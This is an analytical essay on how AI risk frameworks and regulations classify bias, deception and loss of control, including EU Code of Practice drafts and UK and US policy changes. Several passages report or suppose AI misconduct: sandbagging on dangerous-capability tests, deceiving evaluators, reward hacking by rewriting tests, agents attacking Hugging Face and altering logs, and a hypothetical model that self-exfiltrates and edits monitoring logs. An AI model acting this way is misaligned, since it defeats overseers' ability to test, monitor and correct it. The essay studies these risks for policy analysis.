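The Bletchley Declaration discusses risk in two passages. One covers AI in areas such as housing, employment and justice, and says that fairness, bias mitigation and privacy need attention. The other covers highly capable general-purpose models, which may cause harm through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. The signatories called fairness, bias and privacy critically important, but their division suggests that bias is a problem of ordinary AI, even though a company could also use a frontier model to rank job applicants. The declaration mentions deception only in the form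 of deceptive content, such as a faked video, so a model that misled its own developers would have to count as a problem of control.

NAVER's simpler scheme has two classes. "Loss of control" covers AI that severely disempowers humanity, and "misuse" covers people using AI for harmful purposes, such as making biochemical weapons. The company planned to evaluate its most capable systems for early signs of loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance grew sixfold. Neither class covers ordinary accidents, such as a language model inventing an allergy in a patient's notes. NAVER addresses unfair discrimination in an older set of ethics principles rather than in the safety framework.

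SB 53 groups possible incidents by what the model did, once they pass a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user. These categories overlap, since a model that escaped its developer's control and emptied bank accounts would fit both the crime and control categories. The crimes include theft by false pretences, so deception can matter both as fraud against a victim and as a way to evade the developer's control.

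Bias can hardly qualify, because the damage has to come from a single incident, and a hiring model that wrongly rejects people does its harm one application at a time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists a scheme that would make this distinction explicit, by separating "decisive" existential risks from "accumulative" ones that build up from smaller harms. The paper describes the categories in broad surveys of catastrophic risk as "fairly subjective", and its other examples support this. Critch and Russell, for instance, sort risks by accountability, with headings such as "willful indifference" and "state weaponization". A biased hiring model could fall under "willful indifference" if its maker knew about the harm and carried on.

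New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different threshold for critical harm, at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The bill covered harm caused through weapons or through crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human intervention. It did not use the phrase "loss of control", but developers would have had to report a model that acted without a user's request if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that rewrote it largely on California's model. Articles about the RAISE Act from the summer of 2025 may therefore describe categories that are no longer in the law.

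### What happened to "malfunctions"

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm arises. Malicious use covers cases where somebody means to do damage. Malfunctions are cases where a system fails or does something nobody wanted. Systemic risks come from widespread use, and can arise even if every system works as its makers intended.

In the 2025 edition, the malfunctions category covered reliability, bias and loss of control. It therefore included a chatbot's wrong medical advice, a hiring tool that marks down women and a scenario in which humanity can't regain control of AI. All three are unintended, so catching criminals won't prevent them. Grouping them together doesn't mean they are equally likely or that the same fix would work for all three.

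The malfunctions category in the 2026 edition covers only reliability and loss of control. The systemic category now covers labour markets and human autonomy, whereas in 2025 it covered labour markets, the global gap in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. According to a footnote, the new scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition, "which also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright".

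Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the 2026 report, writes in a foreword that the team narrowed its scope after extensive consultation to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. He argues that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. To support the narrower scope, the team also cites the passage on frontier risks in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, and acknowledges that a separate passage recognised fairness, human rights and privacy.

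Nothing in this explanation suggests that bias had become rarer or less harmful, but a reader who compared the two contents pages without reading the footnote could easily think it had.

The new boundary is also hard to apply consistently. The 2026 edition still covers scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, which are present harms that criminals can cause without the newest models. One reason to include fake images could be that better models make them more convincing. But similar reasoning applies to hiring bias, because more employers may use a better model to screen applicants, which would spread any bias it has. "At the frontier" therefore doesn't fully explain why the edition kept fake images but dropped the biased hiring tool.

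Bengio and colleagues warn readers that their Safety Report and the EU use the term "systemic risk" differently. In the report, it means a risk from widespread use of AI, such as job losses across an economy. In the EU's AI Act, it means a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A model that helped a terrorist make a nerve agent could therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act, but the Safety Report would class this as malicious use. Loss of control is a malfunction in the Safety Report but a systemic risk in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

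### Seven domains at MIT

The domain taxonomy of the AI Risk Repository is much broader. Its seven domains are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors and misuse, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harms, and AI system safety, failures and limitations. It sorts by subject, but the subjects are of different types. "Discrimination" names a harm, "malicious actors" names the people responsible, and "AI system safety" names the technology that fails. (The repository has a separate causal taxonomy for who or what causes a risk, whether on purpose, and when.)

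Overlap is unavoidable in such a scheme. A false news story that a government produces with AI could go under misinformation or under malicious actors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the 24 subdomains in a survey of experts. An appendix says that the repository's designers meant the subdomains to be mutually exclusive, but a footnote in the main text says that "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities" overlap in practice, since an AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. According to the footnote, the designers assigned each risk to its most relevant domain.

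Bias has two subdomains, one for unfair discrimination and misrepresentation and one for systems that perform worse for some groups. An expert in the survey described a case that doesn't fit clearly into either. If a government adopts a model because the model is biased against Uyghurs, the result is discrimination, but the act looks more like misuse.

Loss of control has no subdomain of its own. The active version comes closest to "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The passive version, in which people delegate too much, comes closest to "loss of human agency and autonomy", which is in the human-computer interaction domain. A researcher who searched only the "AI system safety" domain would therefore find the active version but miss the passive one.

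### Deception has no settled place

Deception is the hardest of the three to place because people can use AI to deceive others, ordinary use can lead to deception as a side effect, and a system can deceive people to avoid oversight. Park and colleagues therefore divide its risks among three headings. Malicious use includes election interference and fraud, such as scams that use a cloned voice. Structural effects include lasting false beliefs and political polarisation, which may follow when chatbots tell people what they want to hear. Loss of control includes a system that cheats on a safety test, for example by hiding what it can do.

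The MIT taxonomy also divides deception among three domains. It puts inadvertently deceptive information under misinformation, and fraud and scams under malicious actors. Its AI system safety domain has one subdomain that includes deception as a dangerous capability and another that covers misaligned systems using deception to reach their goals. The 2026 Safety Report puts people who deceive others with AI under malicious use, and systems that deceive their overseers under loss of control.

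*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) is for companies and governments that want to set the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Its eight categories are mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxicity, discrimination, and socioeconomic disruption. The paper also treats deceiving evaluators as a risk that affects the other categories. Developers find out whether a model is dangerous mainly by testing it, so a model that can deceive its evaluators makes the test results for weapons or cyberattacks unreliable too.

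In one hypothetical scenario, a model recognises a test of whether it can help build weapons and deliberately does badly. The developer concludes that the model is safe and releases it, and the model then helps a terrorist build a weapon of mass destruction.

The documents would classify this story very differently. The Bletchley Declaration would treat the attack as misuse and the cheating as a problem of control. NAVER's framework clearly covers the weapon under misuse, but has no clear place for deception that stops short of disempowering humanity. SB 53 would count the weapon as a catastrophic risk if it could cause enough casualties. The cheating might also be a reportable incident under SB 53, because the test was not designed to elicit deception, though a lawyer could argue that a test is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. Someone coding the case for the MIT repository would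 have to choose among weapons, dangerous capabilities and misaligned goals. Such choices heavily affect counts of how often "deception" appears in lists of AI risks.

Even within the paper by Raman and colleagues, the categories require different kinds of evidence. A model crosses the deception threshold when it is "capable of substantially and persistently deceiving its evaluators" about its abilities or safety, so a model that could deceive them but never did would still cross it. The discrimination threshold concerns results. A model crosses it when it exceeds accepted limits on bias and produces a substantial disparity between groups, which auditors can check by comparing outcomes over time. The threshold for socioeconomic disruption depends partly on government policy, so no laboratory test of a model could establish whether it has been crossed. A system crosses it if it could displace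 many jobs without measures such as a basic income in place, leaving large groups with no means to live.

For discrimination, Raman and colleagues suggest that a ratio of outcomes between 0.8 and 1.2 usually indicates little disparity, provided auditors also check combinations such as race and sex. But the same gap can fall inside or outside this range depending on which group the auditor puts first. If a bank approves 65% of applicants from one group and 53% from another, the ratio is 0.82 when the smaller figure is divided by the larger, and 1.23 the other way round.

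A November 2024 draft of the paper covered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. After workshops with outside experts, the team added discrimination and other harms that build up gradually, arguing that the most likely damage would come from the combined effect of AI systems in critical areas. They also worried that company frameworks focused too much on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities and too little on current hazards. A year later, Bengio and colleagues did the opposite, removing bias from the Safety Report after their own consultation.

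### How far risks in one category differ

Readers can tell little from a shared heading about how likely or severe the risks under it are. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge both in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In three rounds between September and November 2025, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was in the five years to 2030. They did this for each risk they knew about. "Catastrophic" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

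The panel estimated that, without further safeguards, the chance of catastrophe was 21.5% from dangerous capabilities and about 17% from AI that pursues its own goals. Both risks are in the AI system safety domain. Weapons and cyberattacks are in another domain, but their estimate of 21.0% was closer to the one for dangerous capabilities than the 17% was. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%.

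Differences within a category become clearer when the experts assume "pragmatic mitigations" (cost-effective efforts by companies and governments). In the socioeconomic and environmental domain, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, or an AI race between companies or states, fell from 16.6% to 7%. The estimate for power centralisation fell only from 18.0% to 11%. With mitigations, the estimate was also 11% for inequality and unemployment, and 12% for environmental harm. An AI race had tied for the highest severity score without mitigations, but with them the experts considered it less likely to cause a catastrophe than these three other risks.

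Saeri and colleagues caution that higher starting figures have more room to fall. This can't be the whole explanation, because power centralisation started higher than competitive dynamics and fell less. But different people rated different risks, which weakens the comparison. Only 34 panel members claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 68 in competitive dynamics, and experts may have imagined different mitigations.

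Average severity hides some of these differences. On a scale from 1 to 5, the five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe ranged from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. One anonymous expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of "substantial" harm (level 3), a 30% chance of "severe" harm (level 4) and no chance of catastrophe, which still averages 3.3, close to the top five. A regulator worried about steady damage and one worried about the worst case could therefore rank the same risks differently.

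The word "catastrophic" also covers very different events. For discrimination it means global systemic oppression, and for privacy it may mean a total surveillance state. Weapons and environmental harm both came to 12% with mitigations, but one expert may have been thinking of a million deaths and another of $100 billion in damage. Taken literally, the scale equates each death with $100,000, far less than the values US regulators use when weighing the cost of saving a life. Saeri and colleagues accept that the levels may not match across types of harm.

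Experts in the study judged that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe without further safeguards. A heading on the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that these risks "carry" that probability, and only the text underneath attributes it to expert judgment. The paper describes the figures more carefully, as summaries of expert belief rather than measured frequencies. It also notes that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and that people already worried about AI may have been more willing to take part.

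The separate risk estimates also can't be added up to give an overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the same underlying events caused most of them, the overall chance could be little higher than the 21.5% for the largest single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. Overlapping categories make the sum even less meaningful, because the same bioweapon might count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

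When all the experts could choose the three risks that worried them most, the order changed again. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Overreliance on AI came eighth, though it ranked only twentieth by severity. This may be partly because experts could now choose risks outside their own field.

Even 24 subdomains can be too coarse. "Weapons & cyberattacks" covers both a state that builds autonomous weapons and a lone criminal with an off-the-shelf AI tool. Saeri and colleagues kept them together because a longer list would have asked too much of their volunteers, who already had to rate harms, vulnerable groups and responsibilities. A minister who sees the figure of 21.0% can't tell whether the experts were more worried about states or criminals. That difference matters for policy because export controls might restrain states but do little about criminals.

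## Who changes the groupings, and what follows when a risk is moved?

A drafting committee can change a risk's status by moving one line to another appendix, and a minister can do so by letter. The effect depends on how the category is used. A heading in a survey of the science mostly affects what people read about, but in a regulatory code it can determine which tests a company must run before releasing a model.

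### Discrimination in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act defines the term broadly and leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a law firm's guide, gives the dates of the Code's four versions.

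| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN risks; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Compulsory |
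| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | On a separate list, "for potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example that signatories must draw on when they look for further systemic risks |

Discrimination therefore left the compulsory list in the third draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, had objected that the first draft put bias last and treated it narrowly, despite ample research on bias in existing models (CDT, 2024).

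The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* discussed discrimination more fully, giving the example of a model that passes illegal discriminatory patterns on to many products built with it. Its drafters also explained that they chose the compulsory risks partly because model providers could assess them. Three months later, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the other list.

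Loss of control stayed compulsory throughout, though its name and contents changed. The second draft renamed it "loss of human oversight" and added automated AI research to it. The third restored the old name because respondents had found it clearer. The final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition is much easier to meet than the one in the 2026 Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired.

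### What "optional" meant

Critics of the third draft said it had made assessing discrimination optional, which was roughly right. A provider had to assess discrimination if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose a systemic risk of discrimination, and if that risk was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities" (those that match or exceed the most advanced models'). The provider itself judged whether this duty applied. The drafters also blurred whether the assessment was required, since their commentary mentions additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate".

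Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, overstated the change. They wrote that if the Chinese company DeepSeek signed the Code, it would not have to address bias in its R1 model at all. That would be true only if the conditions were unmet. They also quoted the drafters calling something optional for the other risks, but the drafters were referring to risk tiers, not the risks themselves.

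A risk tier is a measurable level of danger. One example the drafters gave is a model that can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state's hackers, at no more than the cost of human experts. Under the third draft, providers had to define tiers for each of the four compulsory risks, including a tier they considered unacceptable. They did not have to define tiers for discrimination, even if they had selected it for assessment.

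CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) also points out that the draft required independent assessors to examine only the risks the provider had identified. If a provider left out discrimination, the assessors did not have to ask why.

The final text closed part of the gap. Every signatory now has to list possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination. It must then decide which of them are systemic, and what happens next depends on that decision.

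| Duty under the final Code | The four listed risks | Discrimination, if the provider finds it systemic | Discrimination, if the provider does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider whether the risk is systemic | No need: the Code has settled it | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, estimate the risk and monitor it after release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Define measurable tiers based on what the model can do | Yes | Only if tiers suit the risk | No |
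| Hold back or fix the model if the risk is unacceptable | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a company has built a model that rates identical CVs lower when the applicant's name sounds foreign. The company must test whether the model can help with cyberattacks, whatever it expects to find. For discrimination, it first has to ask whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. If older and weaker models show the same bias, the company can argue that the risk isn't specific to those capabilities and end its assessment there. A long-standing harm is therefore easier to leave out than a new one. The company would still have to tell the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, how it looked for risks, so an official could challenge the decision.

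### The drafters' reasons and the replies

The drafters gave two reasons in their commentary for removing risks from the compulsory list. They wanted the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought that other parts of the AI Act, along with EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, dealt better with the rest. They described some of the removed risks as serious.

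*Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter from opponents including the Ada Lovelace Institute and 5Rights Foundation, reports further arguments from defenders of the change. They said that companies could comply more easily if the Code resembled their existing safety frameworks. They also said that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products, so the firms that build those products should deal with them. On this view, a general-purpose model only supplies text to the hiring tool that rejects people.

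The Act's wording partly supports the drafters. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", before it mentions effects on health, safety or fundamental rights. But the politicians who had negotiated the Act for the European Parliament and the member states protested to the Commission in March 2025. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the negotiators argued that systemic risks can also come simply from many people using a model. The negotiators also objected that a code of practice should not narrow what legislators had agreed.

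One of the Act's recitals, which explain a law without imposing duties, lists harmful bias and discrimination among the systemic risks. The critics therefore have a good case about what the legislators wanted, but the drafters' reading of the enacted definition is also plausible.

The drafters' reading also doesn't automatically exclude discrimination. CDT cites research from early 2024 in which larger language models were more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, even though they interpreted the dialect more accurately. If this is also true of today's most advanced models, a form of discrimination grows with capability and could pass the drafters' test. Someone would have to repeat the research on them to find out.

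The argument that other laws fill the gap is weaker. CDT points out that most of the Act's duties on fundamental rights apply to AI systems, meaning finished products, and that many products fall outside the high-risk categories those duties cover. A small firm that builds a hiring tool may be unable to remove a bias in the underlying model. The third draft didn't require the model's provider to tell the firm what it had done to detect bias. The platform law's duty to assess risks covers only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the digital markets law has no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

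Product makers still share responsibility. A bank can see whom it turns down, which its model provider can't. It would be sensible to make each firm responsible for the part of the risk it can measure. The second draft suggested a similar division when it described discrimination passing from models to products.

The open letter also cited the 2025 Safety Report as evidence of an international consensus that bias belongs on such lists, but the 2026 edition dropped bias, which weakened that argument somewhat. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final Code. He also joined other members of Parliament in accusing the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker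 rules on assessing risks.

### Britain's Security Institute

When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, later renamed it the AI Security Institute, and in February 2025 the Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* recalled Sunak's promise. Ten days after the new name was announced, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

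Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change". His ministerial statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), describes the new name as a better reflection of priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is hard to reconcile with the remit Sunak announced, but it could still be a fair account of how the staff had spent most of their time, since an agency's remit is often wider than its work. Checking would require a count of what the institute tested before and after the renaming. Kyle did make some changes. In his letter, he announced a new team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country.

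Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told The Independent that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms such as bias. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Kyle's letter partly answered this by naming a scheme that supports the development of remedies for bias and a programme on the responsible adoption of AI. But funding remedies doesn't show how biased the newest models are, and the AI Security Institute was well placed to find that out because it already tested them.

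Unlike in the EU, no company gained or lost a legal duty, because the institute tests models but doesn't license them. But Britain stood to lose public knowledge about bias in advanced models.

"Security" covered a fairly wide range of risks. Kyle's letter kept loss of control under that heading, citing the Safety Report's warning that risks may come from the models themselves, and also included fraud and child sexual abuse. A month later, the EU's drafters left child sexual abuse material on a secondary list with discrimination, although both governments wanted to concentrate on the gravest dangers.

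### New words in Washington

American officials kept the word "bias" and changed what it referred to. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US AI Safety Institute, had sent the institute's research partners a new agreement. In it, NIST dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked the partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In July the administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk.

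A researcher who follows the new sense of "bias" might never check whether a model ranks Black applicants below equally qualified white ones. The order on "woke AI" from the same month also gave companies that sell to federal agencies a commercial reason to care about the new sense. Counting the word "bias" in official documents would not reveal this change in meaning.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Yet the centre's announced tasks still included testing for dangers from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name, and both institutes kept much the same core of work on weapons and hacking.

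In September 2026 President Trump proposed a larger change, arguing at the United Nations that advanced AI should be called "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. He also said that whoever wins it "wins". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, treats the speech as the latest in a series of broken metaphors. The older name was also partly branding. The computer scientist John McCarthy chose it for a 1955 funding proposal, largely to set the project apart from cybernetics, then the leading approach.

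The new name would confuse discussion more than the old one does. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. If officials apply it to every advanced model, readers can't tell whether a warning about super intelligence concerns a product on sale now or a machine that somebody expects in ten years.

Sinha goes further and argues that such terms distort people's understanding and derail policy, but the history of a word can't establish those effects. Legal definitions offer some protection. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, regardless of what a president calls the model.

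### Is this securitization?

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of what happens when officials start to describe a problem as a matter of security. They call the process securitization. Somebody with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as the nation. If the audience accepts this, the government can take exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. A declaration that the audience hasn't accepted is only a "securitizing move". The theory is about the declaration's effects, so it applies whether or not the danger is real.

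The British case fits the theory best, but only partly. Kyle announced the new name at a security conference, and in his statement he referred to defending "our democratic way of life". Bias was dropped because it didn't count as a security problem, much as the theory predicts. But the measures that followed were a new team, some partnerships and more testing, which are things governments do every year without declaring an emergency.

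Didier Bigo, a critic of the original theory, argues that security agencies do more to define threats through their daily routines than politicians do through dramatic speeches. His version suits an institute that works with defence scientists and the Home Office. But it is hard to say what would count against it, since nearly any cooperation with a security agency would fit it.

The theory explains very little of what happened in Brussels. The drafters put discrimination on the secondary list without claiming that the EU faced an emergency, and they justified the decision by citing a legal definition and other existing laws. For the remaining four risks, they imposed ordinary regulatory duties of testing, reporting and monitoring. Since they demoted discrimination without using the language of security, that language may not have been the main cause in London either, and officials in both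 places may simply have wanted a shorter list.

Among the American changes, Lutnick's complaint about national security as a cover is close to what the theory calls desecuritization, the return of a subject to normal politics. Trump's "whoever wins" is closer to a securitizing move, but the danger it implies is that a rival country will win. An audience that accepted it would be more likely to tolerate removing safety rules than adding new ones. So a speaker who describes AI as a security matter doesn't necessarily want it controlled more tightly.

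### Do companies profit from talk of catastrophe?

Many critics suspect that commercial interest explains why official lists keep catastrophic risks and drop bias. A product that might end civilisation sounds powerful, which may attract investors. Strict rules on such products could keep out smaller rivals. And if critics focus on extinction, a company may face fewer questions about bias in its hiring software.

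Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues see the EU's third draft as a sign that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". They cite, among other evidence, a workshop where a participant spoke of the need to reduce the burden on AI companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out. The open letter adds that nearly all the company frameworks the drafters cited do not meaningfully address human rights. Together, these points make it plausible that companies' preferences shaped the list.

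They don't show that companies gained from talk of catastrophe. A company that wanted as few duties as possible would also have tried to remove loss of control, since a signatory must test for it and hold back a model that fails. However, accepting a duty that resembles a company's existing policy is cheaper than taking on a new one.

The idea that strict rules shut out competitors has some support. In *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary on the third draft, Hugging Face complained that the draft kept two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk, and worried about the effect on smaller organisations. But Meta, which could easily afford to comply, refused to sign the final Code, so at least one very large company did not see the rules as an advantage.

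OpenAI's record fits a different version of the suspicion, in which a company likes the prestige of general warnings but dislikes specific duties. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that AI could do the world significant harm and proposed a licensing agency. A month later, *TIME* reported that the company had lobbied EU officials to weaken the AI Act. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harms from the largest models. A company that wanted regulation as a barrier to rivals would have had little reason to resist either measure.

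Anthropic fits the critics' argument less well. It endorsed SB 53, California's later and milder law, in September 2025. The following month David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. The endorsement may have demanded little of Anthropic, which already published a safety framework, but a public quarrel with the administration is a strange outcome for a company acting in its own interest.

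Warnings have also helped create expectations that companies must now meet. The Code and SB 53 both impose duties concerning loss of control, a danger that the heads of the leading laboratories helped publicise when they signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Nobody can show that the laws depended on those signatures, so only part of the compliance bill can be treated as a cost of the warnings. Sinha counts roughly one wave of public alarm a year since 2023. The September 2026 wave followed two events that are difficult to see as marketing: the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

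On balance, the commercial argument helps explain what companies say and which rules they will tolerate. It does much less to explain why people believe in catastrophic risk, because many of those who signed the 2023 warnings were academics with no model to sell. It also can't show whether the warnings are true, since a company can profit from warning about a real danger.

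## Do bias, deception and loss of control share causes?

Bias, deception and loss of control could be connected even if people have commercial or political reasons for listing them together. The best argument for a connection begins with training. Developers can't write down everything they want from a system, so they train it on something they can measure. The system may then do well on the measure while doing things nobody wanted.

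### Training on a stand-in

Developers first train language models to predict the next word on a web page, but users want them to follow instructions helpfully and safely. *Desired behaviors*, a study of how machine learning acquired an ethics of its own, describes this gap as a technical origin of what researchers call the alignment problem. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* treats social bias as one form of the same problem.

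An algorithm can produce bias when it uses a stand-in for what it is meant to measure. One algorithm ranked American patients by predicted cost instead of illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, found that at the score that automatically qualified patients for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

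Misleading answers can arise in a similar way. People who rate a chatbot's answers reward the ones that seem right or pleasant, so training can make the chatbot more likely to state a falsehood confidently if raters like it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes models that, in controlled conversations, misled vulnerable users and behaved normally with others.

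With an agent, the same mistake can produce unwanted goals. Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of automated tests. The agent can earn the reward by writing a good program or by rewriting the tests. If extra access to the computer makes the tests easier to rewrite, training may also reinforce seeking that access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to learn how a scorer worked fit this pattern, although one test can't show what in their training produced the behaviour.

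In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) checked whether one kind of training affects several faults at once. They trained four small models on general human preferences and tested them before and after. On average, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150% and accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell by 25%, while the models got 31% better at recognising immoral acts.

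These results suggest a common cause of bias and falsehood, but they could also arise if the models had simply become readier to say yes. In the stereotype test, models had to say whether they agreed with 1,152 prejudiced statements, and in the ethics test, whether 983 immoral acts were against human morality. A model that said yes more often would look both more prejudiced and more ethical. Li and colleagues themselves suspect that the training made models more inclined to agree with users. Most of the increase in bias and the loss of truthfulness also came at an early stage, when the models were imitating preferred answers and not yet optimising for any reward.

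A more basic problem with the argument is that "trained on the wrong thing" describes a type of mistake. Two failures of the same type can have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the other. Health systems can reduce the bias in the hospital algorithm by predicting illness instead of cost, but that wouldn't make a chatbot more honest or stop an agent from tampering with its tests.

### How bias can arise without goals

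The hospital algorithm only gave each patient a score. It made no plans and had no goal that hiding its errors would serve, so its bias is little evidence of whether a more capable system would resist control.

Bias can also enter through the choice of data. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* gives the example of a stroke model that used colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury as predictors. These are not relevant to stroke but identify people who use a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

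*Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave well, can increase implicit racial bias by making them less aware of race. The researchers tested whether models registered the racial meaning of "black" and "white", which can refer to colours or to people. A model that misses the racial meaning is also less able to detect a stereotype.

Training can also cause these failures when the data contains no bad examples. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers gave models further training on answers that were all appropriate in their original setting, so checking each one for prejudice or dishonesty would have found nothing wrong. Failures on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, because the models carried behaviour from a setting where it was appropriate into one where it wasn't. Privacy failures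 also rose, from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

### From deception to loss of control

The case for a causal chain is stronger, at least from deception to loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a passage from the EU's Code of Practice that lists deception as a possible source of loss of control, along with self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

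People control an AI system by finding out what it does and then retraining it, restricting it or shutting it down. Deception makes it harder to find out what the system does. For example, a model might behave well in a safety test, gain access to real servers and copy itself to outside computers. If it also edited the logs that engineers use to monitor it, they might not notice until the copies were running elsewhere, even though they could have stopped the model earlier had they known.

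Parts of this scenario have happened on a small scale. The selectively dishonest models in the survey passed standard tests for toxicity and flattery, and the July agents altered some of the logs that investigators later relied on. Neither case was a loss of control in the strict sense.

Loss of control requires more than a system's willingness to deceive. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in advanced models, lists the capabilities involved as agency, deception, awareness of its own situation, the ability to copy and adapt itself, and skill at AI research. The system also needs a tendency to use these capabilities against its overseers and access to resources such as passwords, money and computing power, and it has to keep running after people try to stop it. The July agents had enough skill and access to attack another company, but their activity fell sharply once many of their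 runs had ended.

Loss of control doesn't require deception either. Passive loss of control can happen with entirely honest systems, so a perfect lie detector would prevent only some of the ways of losing control.

Some definitions make the link between deception and loss of control look firmer than it is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that some texts describe AI as operating beyond human "oversight" rather than beyond human control. If deceiving overseers counts as escaping oversight, then deception leads to loss of control by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

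### Is there a path from bias to loss of control?

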